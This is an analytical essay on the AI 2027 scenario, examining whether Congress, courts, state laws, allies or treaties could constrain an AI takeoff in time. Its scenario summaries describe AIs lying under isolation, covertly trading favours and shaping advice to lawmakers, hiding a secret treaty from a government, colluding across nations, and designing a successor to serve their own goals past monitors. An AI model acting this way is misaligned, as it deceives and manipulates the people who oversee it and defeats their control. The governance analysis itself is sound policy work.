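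AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to immense public pressure and the committee members' own fear of misalignment. But the leak, the subpoenas and the foreign summits all happen before the story splits into two endings, so the same outside pressure precedes both, and the committee is free to ignore it.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders convince themselves that the problem is solved. In November China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them. The committee gives the newest model, Agent-5, more freedom to act in industry, lobbying and defence.

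By December the most powerful members of Congress finally have direct access to Agent-5, OpenBrain's best AI. But they have it only as users, and the system is quietly trading favours and shaping the advice it gives them. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

### Rivals join the committee

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, so they have to write to one another in English, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers catch the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in text that people can read, but it makes research only about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

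OpenBrain has now lost most of its lead over DeepCent. In November the President negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies, who want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They agree to a soft form of nationalisation in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The deal works because those companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. They had asked for regulation in July and lost, and they now get a share of control by giving up their own projects.

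The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Its first task is to decide whom the AIs should obey. The Spec, which sets out the goals and rules OpenBrain trains its models to follow, had been vague about this but seemed to put the company's leaders at the top.

Under the new rules, the full committee must approve any change to the Spec, though AI 2027 doesn't specify whether that means every member or a majority. The committee also writes a chain of command into the Spec. An order the committee has formally approved overrides one from an individual project leader, and a project leader's order overrides one from anybody else in the project. If OpenBrain's chief executive told the AI to start a project that the committee had voted to stop, the AI would refuse. The President oversees the whole structure, but the scenario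 doesn't give his personal orders a separate rank.

Two further rules guard against a member using the AI to seize power. Under the Spec, AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can also read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so a member who asked for help in outmanoeuvring a colleague would have to assume the colleague would see the answer. This second rule doesn't cover consumers' conversations, but consumers don't have access to the most powerful models.

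These rules protect committee members from one another, but they don't give Congress, a court or any other outsider the right to read the logs or overrule the committee.

### What the committee does with its power

In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats consider several ways out of the race, including pausing AI development, merging their research into one international project, and creating a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries have been working on technology to check compliance, but neither believes it can guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in. They adopt none of these options, and the United States tightens its export controls and requires chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that can report the chips' location.

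A similar choice comes up in February 2028. The President and OpenBrain's chief executive now take most of their hard questions to Safer-3, an AI that is better than top human experts at nearly everything. It sets out three strategies: do nothing and fall behind China, race hard for victory, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses to race. AI 2027 presents this as his decision rather than a committee vote.

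The committee then has to deal with the November 2028 presidential election, in which the Vice President is running. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members support different candidates, and none of them can get campaign advice in secret because they can read one another's logs. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies the public wants. Others reply that the same argument would apply to the government's opponents.

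The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access. AI 2027 attributes this to the idealism of some members and an unspoken threat that somebody would go to the press if the committee did otherwise. The members also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly to a committee that chose the next President. This is one of the few points after the vote where outside institutions clearly affect a decision, though only because the members anticipate their reaction.

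The committee mostly avoids answering harder questions because other matters seem more pressing. Its members ask Safer-3 whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. They also consider a compromise between their own views, with each member's view counting equally, and wonder whether anything should stop the committee itself from becoming too power-hungry.

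Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4. Some people beg for more time to check whether it is aligned, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on. In May the President tells the public that superhuman AI exists. OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve people's feelings about AI.

In July the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty. They also secretly agree on how to divide resources in space. Safer-4 reports this agreement to the White House, but the Chinese AI hides it from its own government. Both governments accept the public treaty, and no Senate vote appears in the story. By September the opposition candidate is arguing that Congress should control the AI, but the Vice President later wins the election easily.

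AI 2027 expects the committee either to hand control back to democratic institutions or to use AI to end democracy, and treats both outcomes as plausible. It does not expect the committee to be able to hold this much power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics alone.

### How long outsiders have

The leak comes seven months after the superhuman coder and two months before artificial superintelligence in the race ending, so the public learns about Agent-4 when more than three quarters of the takeoff is over. In September, Agent-4 does algorithmic research at about 50 times the human pace. At that speed, the last two months would equal more than eight years of human research.

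In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, so outsiders have six months after the leak instead of two. The takeoff then lasts thirteen months, which is also the median in the takeoff supplement.

There are warnings before the leak in October. In July, five months before superintelligence in the race ending, OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation and the public gets access to Agent-3-mini. People learn from the leak that OpenBrain has a much stronger model, which its own safety team doesn't trust.

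Congress achieves little in either ending. It issues subpoenas in October, but no hearing or law controlling OpenBrain follows in the story. In the slowdown ending, it passes payments for workers who have lost their jobs to AI, similar to the cheques Americans received during the COVID pandemic. The payments help people cope with the committee's decisions, but Congress still has no say in those decisions.

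Voters wait even longer. The presidential election comes twenty months after the superhuman coder is developed, and by then superintelligence has existed for seven months, even in the slower ending.

### Not a recommendation

AI 2027 doesn't present its slowdown ending as a plan, although that ending goes well for most people. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write that they aren't mixing prediction with recommendation and hope that what they describe "does not come to pass".

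The AI Futures Project wrote the second ending, the slowdown, by starting from the same crisis in October 2027 and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. It endorses the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but rejects many of the other choices in both endings. It also thinks the slowdown ending rests on optimistic assumptions about how easily OpenBrain could align its AIs. The good outcome depends partly on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. The project included this ending partly as a challenge to AI companies. It thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and would like the companies to describe what success would look like.

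In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in 2028, the public learns about the most important decisions late or not at all, and the President merges the leading American AI projects into one. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by the same team, recommends nearly the opposite. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency from AI companies, and spread power across more companies and countries.

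## Could Congress or the courts act within the window?

Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in thirteen days, and in 1952 the Supreme Court overturned a President's seizure of the steel industry in eight weeks. A takeoff of nine to thirteen months leaves time for either. But Congress is rarely that fast unless the President wants the law, and a court can't act until someone who has been injured sues. The President can act without waiting for anyone, because existing contracts and statutes already give him much of the power he uses in AI 2027.

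### What the President can do alone

The scenario's White House gets its seats on the Oversight Committee by amending an "other transaction" agreement, a Defense Department contract for research and prototypes that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The two sides can set almost any terms and change them as soon as both agree. In June 2025 the department used one to hire OpenAI for up to $200 million.

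The government gets only the terms the company agrees to, though. If OpenBrain refused to share control, the department could end the contract but would gain no right to run the company. An agreement with OpenBrain also wouldn't bind its rivals.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure the government can apply when a company refuses its demands. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Despite this heavy penalty, Anthropic kept its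 restrictions and survived. The appeals court that later upheld the ban noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion in the meantime.

The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law from 1950, gives the President powers that don't depend on consent. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts:

| Part | What it allows | Main limit |
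|---|---|---|
| Title I | Making companies accept government orders and fill them before other work | The President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence |
| Title III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | Direct incentives above $50 million normally need an act of Congress |
| Title VII | Voluntary agreements with industry, and other general powers | Companies can decline to join an agreement |

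In AI 2027, the White House plans in August 2027 to use the Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals. Title I might let officials put OpenBrain's computing jobs ahead of other customers' at those data centres, but the rivals would still own the buildings and could charge for the work. The power to requisition property was in Title II, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense points out. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resisted.

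The Act is even less suited to stopping an AI project. Congress wrote it to get the government more of what it needs, and none of the three titles plainly authorises an order to stop training or using a model. Officials could try to deprive a project of chips by sending them elsewhere, but the company would have a good argument that they were using a supply law to impose a ban. Title III is too small to matter much here, since its $50 million threshold is a two-thousandth of what OpenBrain has spent on data centres by late 2025 in the story.

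Title VII of the Defense Production Act would be more useful early in a takeoff, because it lets officials demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a President who wanted regular reports on a model like Agent-3 could issue a similar one in a day.

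Most of these powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed them for months at a time. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed in early September 2026 extended them again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The new expiry date was December 11, 2026 in the draft text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A few provisions are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but Title I's power over contracts is not. Short extensions give Congress an unusual advantage because it can end that power by not renewing it.

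A House bill would remove that advantage by renewing the Act until 2031. In exchange, the President could use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would be a weak limit, because the President can declare a national emergency himself. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by August.

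Secrecy is the easiest power to use for the President, who can classify information the government owns, produces or controls. Except for nuclear weapons research, a company's private research doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. But a defence contract can bring the research under government control and require clearances for everyone who works on it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the executive's judgement about who should have a clearance deserves great deference.

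Classification limits who can talk about OpenBrain's work, but it doesn't limit the work itself. Officials also aren't allowed to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. Members of Congress don't need clearances, though their staff do, but in practice the executive branch chooses whom to brief.

### Two weeks or two years

Most bills never become law, and important ones that do often take longer than the whole of AI 2027's takeoff.

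| Law | Starting point | Signature | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic relief (CARES Act) | Senate bill, March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 days |
| Bank rescue | Treasury draft, September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 13 days |
| TikTok divestiture | House bill, March 5, 2024 | April 24, 2024 | 7 weeks |
| Sarbanes–Oxley accounting reform | House bill, February 14, 2002 | July 30, 2002 | 5½ months |
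| Dodd–Frank financial reform | Administration proposal, June 17, 2009 | July 21, 2010 | 13 months |
| CHIPS and Science Act | First chip subsidy bill, June 10, 2020 | August 9, 2022 | 26 months |

Dodd–Frank took about a year to become law, as long as the median takeoff in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules. If Congress began designing a permanent AI regulator on the day OpenBrain built its superhuman coder, it would struggle to finish before superintelligence arrived.

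The three fastest laws passed under favorable conditions. In 2008 and 2020, a crisis was visible to everyone. When the House voted down the bank rescue on September 29, 2008, the Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day, and the House approved a revised version that Friday. There was no such panic before the TikTok law, but its supporters had been making the case since Trump tried to ban the app in 2020. In each case the administration wanted a law. The Treasury wrote the first draft of the bank rescue, its secretary negotiated the pandemic bill with senators, and Biden's officials gave technical advice on the TikTok bill.

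Congress can also save time by putting new text into an unrelated bill that has already passed one house. It passed the bank rescue in a bill about mental health insurance, and the TikTok law in one that was originally about veterans' care. According to the Congressional Record, lawmakers did the same with the September 2026 stopgap, putting it into a bill on African trade.

When Congress acted quickly, it also left wide discretion to the executive. The Treasury told Congress in 2008 that it needed the money to buy troubled mortgage assets. Eleven days after the bill was signed, it announced that it would buy shares in banks instead. The 2024 TikTok law let the President decide whether a sale of the app met its requirements. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending that instruction until TikTok's owner completed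 a deal a year later.

Congress can still make important changes in thirteen days of bargaining. The Treasury's original three-page draft would have prevented any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress removed that clause, released the money in stages and created an inspector general. A White House asking for emergency control of AI might seek a similar exemption from court review, and Congress would have time to refuse it.

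### Congress in 2027

Republicans controlled both houses when Kokotajlo and his co-authors described Congress as slow, divided or deferential, but Democrats won both in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Congress run by the opposition has less reason to defer to the President, and Democrats will control the committees before the story's March 2027 starting date.

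Congress still can't easily pass a law that the president opposes. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need around 31 more votes in the House and eleven in the Senate. When Congress has the votes, an override is quick. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill on December 23, 2020, and both houses had overridden the veto by January 1. That bill passes every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that couldn't pass alone. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want to use the current bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

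Congress has had plenty of warning about frontier AI but has not yet passed a comprehensive law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still passing their own rules in December because there was no comprehensive federal legislation.

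Of the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing the problem in AI 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists its requirements for independent audits and incident reports. The Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters most because Agent-4 never leaves OpenBrain. If the Act had been in force in the story's September 2027, the secretary could have suspended Agent-4's use the day the safety team raised the alarm.

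But only the secretary could have done it, and the secretary would have served a President who was backing OpenBrain. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. These bills would give the executive a clear legal power to stop an AI, which it now lacks, but would not give anyone else a way to make it use that power.

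Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, and it has supporters in both parties. The bill was still changing six months later, a period two thirds as long as the scenario's takeoff. Lau and colleagues cite a report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones, and might go ahead without Obernolte. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

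### State laws that start late

States have passed frontier AI laws, but companies often get a long time to prepare. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require audits until 2028. On AI 2027's dates, New York's law would be in force throughout the takeoff, but in the race ending, superintelligence would arrive before the first Illinois audit.

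California's frontier AI law took effect faster, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A company like OpenBrain would therefore have to give California some information about Agent-3's risks even if it never released the model.

These laws give state officials information and a reason to sue, but little power to stop anything. New York's penalties reach $3 million for a repeat violation, which OpenBrain could treat as a running cost. Federal opposition can also hinder state legislation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill in the state, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had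 cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state rules on audits and incident reports, though Trahan's revision would leave stricter ones in place.

### Subpoenas, hearings and money

Congressional committees can call hearings quickly and without the President's signature. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported on Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. By the end of November, committees in both houses had scheduled Nvidia's chief executive to testify in early December, about five weeks after the story broke. In AI 2027, a hearing five weeks after the October leak would fall in November, only weeks before superintelligence arrives in the race ending.

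A subpoena works quickly if the recipient cooperates or the Justice Department is willing to prosecute. A House committee subpoenaed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, in September 2021, and a grand jury indicted him for refusing about seven weeks later. Without the department's help, it takes much longer. The Senate subpoenaed the classified-advertising website Backpage in October 2015, and the company resisted for eleven months before running out of options. Officials can hold out even longer. The House subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 but did not hear from him until June 2021.

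OpenBrain would have good reasons to cooperate with a congressional committee, including its need for public support, but it could also say that its contract made its answers classified. Committees can hear classified evidence in private, which would inform a few legislators, but they couldn't easily use what they learned to build public pressure.

Leading House Democrats have also asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents and signs of misalignment within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies have no legal duty to agree. But if OpenBrain had honoured a request like this in September 2027, Congress would have learned about Agent-4 roughly a month before the newspapers did.

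Control over spending is Congress's strongest traditional power, but a clumsy way to control a private company. Lawmakers could bar the Pentagon from spending money on its OpenBrain contract. That might remove the government from the Oversight Committee, but OpenBrain could continue with its investors' money. The ban would also have to be part of a spending bill that the President signed or that Congress passed over his veto. Congress struggles to pass spending bills. Cowan (2026), in *House passes funding bill to avert government shutdown*, reports that Congress had finished none of the year's twelve spending bills by September 1, 2026, after three partial shutdowns totaling 161 days.

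### How fast a court can rule

A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, without waiting on a legislative calendar. In March 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked deportations under an 18th-century wartime law the same day migrants sued. But such orders can be short-lived, and the Supreme Court lifted that one about three weeks later because the migrants had sued in the wrong place.

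The best precedent for a dispute over control of an industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. A second judge refused to intervene the next day, but a third ruled for the companies on April 29. The Supreme Court heard the case in mid-May. It ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2, fifty-five days after the seizure, and he returned the mills at once.

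In 1952, the Defense Production Act still allowed the President to requisition property. Truman's lawyers told the Court that he had relied on his general powers as President because the Act's procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency. A President who seized data centres today would be in a weaker legal position, since Congress has let that part of the Act expire.

The steel companies had what a court needs to decide a case. They had standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government had caused and a court could fix. Their legal claim was that no law let Truman take their property. Nobody disputed the facts, because the President had announced the seizure on television.

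Few people in AI 2027 would have a similar claim. Rival companies could sue if the government took their computing power, but their leaders agree not to as part of a deal. An employee who lost a clearance would have to overcome *Egan*. Under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), individual members of Congress usually can't sue the executive for weakening Congress. A citizen who feared that Agent-4 would kill everyone would share that injury with the whole population, and courts normally leave such complaints to elected politicians.

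Secrecy makes standing harder to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a secret surveillance programme. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they couldn't show that the government was watching them or was certain to do so. Anyone challenging OpenBrain before the October leak would have a similar problem.

A lawsuit over safety would also lack a legal basis, because no federal statute prohibits a company from running an AI that its own researchers distrust. A judge could be convinced that Agent-4 was dangerous and still have no law to apply. If the FRONTIER Act were in force and the secretary had issued an order, OpenBrain could sue to overturn it, but an outsider would find it much harder to force the secretary to issue one.

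### Anthropic's seven months in court

The Anthropic dispute is the closest thing to a test of how courts would handle a fight between an AI company and the executive branch. Anthropic had standing, money and published statements from the officials involved. It challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, 2026, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced the plan to cut the company off (O'Keefe, 2026, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). The final ruling, also for Anthropic, came on August 27 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but found that officials' "words and deeds" contradicted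 the reasons they gave in court. The law in that case also applied only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that openly enforcing a contract was neither.

The appeals court in Washington was much more cautious. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing the financial risk to "a single private company" against having judges manage military AI "during an active military conflict". The judges agreed to speed up the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they heard arguments on May 19.

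The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. The law covered "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Unless a higher court overturns the ruling, any AI company negotiating a contract like OpenBrain's has to consider that risk.

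The expedited case took almost seven months from Hegseth's determination to the ruling, and Anthropic could still ask for further review. If the same dispute had begun when AI 2027's superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the ruling would have come in late September, after OpenBrain had built Agent-4. Lin's injunction would have come in the first month, but she relied on officials' public statements. A judge would have less evidence to rely on if the government kept its reasons classified.

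### What each could decide in time

If the story's White House seized rivals' data centres in August 2027, a rival could ask a court for an emergency order within days. At the pace of the steel case, the Supreme Court would rule in October. The courts could also stop the government from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive by force, if the company objected. Courts are best at deciding whether an official had the power to take a specific action against someone. They couldn't decide whether Agent-4 was safe enough to keep using, however long the takeoff lasted, unless Congress had given them a standard to apply.

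Congress could question OpenBrain's leaders in the spring if it knew what to ask. It could pass a short law between July, when OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation, and December, when superintelligence arrives, but almost certainly not one that set up a new agency. After the October leak, Congress could pass a bill in thirteen days, as it did with the bank rescue, and still have weeks to spare. The bill would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and AI 2027 doesn't say whether anyone checked if there was enough support.

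An emergency law would probably be simple, such as a ban on using one model or a pause until a named official was satisfied. O'Keefe argues that Congress can't foresee all the design choices that make a government AI system safe, and proposes that it approve specific uses instead. Legislators writing a bill in two weeks would know even less, so they would probably leave the technical judgements to the executive, as they left the bank rescue to the Treasury. A takeoff of thirteen months instead of nine would allow more hearings and another round of appeals, but not enough time to set up an independent regulator and hire people who could check OpenBrain's claims.

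## Could foreign governments or an international body act within it?

Foreign governments can act in far less than nine months when they know what is happening and control something the outcome depends on. After ten days of talks in July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests. In AI 2027, America's allies learn about OpenBrain's best model from a newspaper, and the model runs in data centres they don't control. China knows more and wants a deal, but the White House doesn't want one.

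### What allies are allowed to see

In the story, OpenBrain's promise to show its models to the British government's AI institute doesn't cover the ones it keeps in-house. The real UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release since 2024, sometimes with their safeguards switched off to see what the underlying model can do. But it depends on voluntary agreements, and no British law entitles it to see a model that a company keeps for its own research.

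If the institute had been among OpenBrain's outside evaluators, it would have seen only the weaker Agent-3-mini, a week before its July release and four months after the superhuman coder arrived.

Companies can give outsiders earlier access, as Anthropic did when METR studied its unreleased models. Britain could ask for the same, but from May 2027 in the story it would also need the US government's consent, because anyone working on OpenBrain's models needs an American security clearance. In August, Britain and the other Five Eyes countries get to question isolated copies of Agent-3. They could learn how capable it is from this, but not how quickly OpenBrain is building its successor.

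### European law and internal models

The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks, though it took more than five years to get them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Companies have extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, including assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 is trained with a hundred times that much computation.

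These duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, as well as AI used only for military or national security purposes. Its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights. OpenBrain would therefore have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply to Agent-4.

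The Commission's best reply would rely on Agent-3-mini, a smaller model that OpenBrain makes by distilling Agent-3. If OpenBrain sold Agent-3-mini in Europe, the Commission could ask how the company had trained it, and might argue that Agent-3 was essential to the product. European courts haven't settled whether that argument works.

Winning it would probably take too long anyway. The Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under a similar law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. National regulators can be much faster. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator acted within two weeks of a data leak at OpenAI, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. But OpenBrain could lose every European customer and still continue its research in America.

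Allies could restrict the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and in AI 2027, Taiwan's TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips in August 2027. Cutting off supply from either company would badly damage OpenBrain over several years but do much less harm in nine months, because the takeoff forecast assumes that better software on existing chips is enough for the takeoff.

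### Ten days in Moscow

International agreements have taken anywhere from weeks to decades.

| Agreement | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Signed June 20, 1963 | Working August 30, 1963 | 10 weeks |
| Partial nuclear test ban | Moscow talks, July 15, 1963 | In force October 10, 1963 | 12 weeks |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | US proposal, December 8, 1953 | Statute in force July 29, 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
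| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 21, 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2, 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Geneva working group, 1980 | In force April 29, 1997 | 17 years |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest of these to what an AI treaty might need. Inspectors can visit private chemical plants, and a member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site it suspects. Diplomats took twelve years to agree on the text, and the treaty took effect more than four years later.

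The test ban was quick partly because most of the work was already done. Talks had begun in Geneva in October 1958 but stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

The negotiators avoided the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space with its own aircraft and instruments. Britain and the United States had already proposed a similar draft treaty in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the public was increasingly afraid of radioactive fallout. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban on July 2, 1963, and negotiators in Moscow initialled the text on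 July 25. The US Senate approved it 80–19 in September.

The treaty also required little of either side. Both countries kept developing nuclear weapons and testing them underground. France and China refused to sign.

AI research during a takeoff is more like the underground tests. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment, but it can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. The two governments could quickly ban something visible, such as building new data centres above a certain size. But OpenBrain already has the data centres it needs, so the ban might barely slow its takeoff.

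### Why the scenario's diplomats do nothing

By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain and DeepCent have equally capable AIs, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. AIs now do all the research in both countries, so China can no longer hope that brilliant researchers will make up for its shortage of chips. It wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if America refuses.

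The diplomats could choose a pause, a joint research project, an inspectorate like the IAEA, war or inaction. The AI Futures Project mentions Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as one model for a joint project. Intelsat launched its first satellite less than eight months after its members signed interim agreements in August 1964, so a joint project can start quickly. But an American company managed Intelsat and owned most of it, and the Soviet Union stayed out, whereas a joint AI project would be pointless without America's main rival.

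The two countries end up doing nothing, which is the only peaceful option that doesn't require them to trust each other. Engineers in both countries think the monitoring technology would work, but their leaders doubt it and are afraid of looking weak.

Better monitoring would help with the distrust, but not much with the fear of looking weak. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each tell their public that the test ban protected children from fallout. A pause in December 2027 would be harder to justify to the public, because China would be accepting a permanent shortage of chips and the United States would be giving up an advantage it expects to grow.

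In the race ending, China's leader fears by November that America could use AI to overthrow his government, and his own safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. The White House turns down China's offer simply because America is winning. The scenario describes no argument about verification at that point, and a perfect inspection system wouldn't have changed the President's mind.

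In the race ending, the United States and China reach a monitored agreement, but not until 2029. They agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor that is supposed to care about both nations. International monitors oversee the replacement, but the old AIs have designed the new one to serve the old AIs' own interests. Checking that the right model is on the right chips doesn't help if nobody can tell what the model's goals are. Verification therefore has to be working while people can still understand the models they inspect.

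### What inspectors would need

If the American and Chinese governments agreed that companies could keep serving customers but had to stop using AI for AI research, inspectors would first need to know where the chips were. In AI 2027, this is fairly easy for the 60% of China's AI computing power that sits in one development zone, which draws 4 gigawatts. The rest is scattered and includes smuggled chips that China would be reluctant to declare. America doesn't start requiring location trackers on chips until December 2027.

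Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The company would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check that the recorded training produced those snapshots.

Shavit designed this to catch large training runs, but much of the work in a software-driven takeoff consists of small experiments and AIs thinking about the results. An AI thinking about research uses chips in much the same way as an AI answering a customer. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to read samples of the AIs' output, which would expose trade secrets and customers' private data. Inspectors would also have trouble controlling ideas researchers already had, because many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple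 enough to pass on in conversation.

The United States and China would each have to allow the other's equipment into data centres they had sealed against the other's hackers. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25%, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American sensor was another attack. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design and test the equipment together for both sides to accept it. The verified slowdown proposed in *AI 2040* would face the same problem. If this joint work took as long as founding the IAEA, it would have had to start in early 2024 for the equipment to be ready when the Agent-4 memo leaked in October 2027.

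### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The real United States and China are at a much earlier stage. They held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

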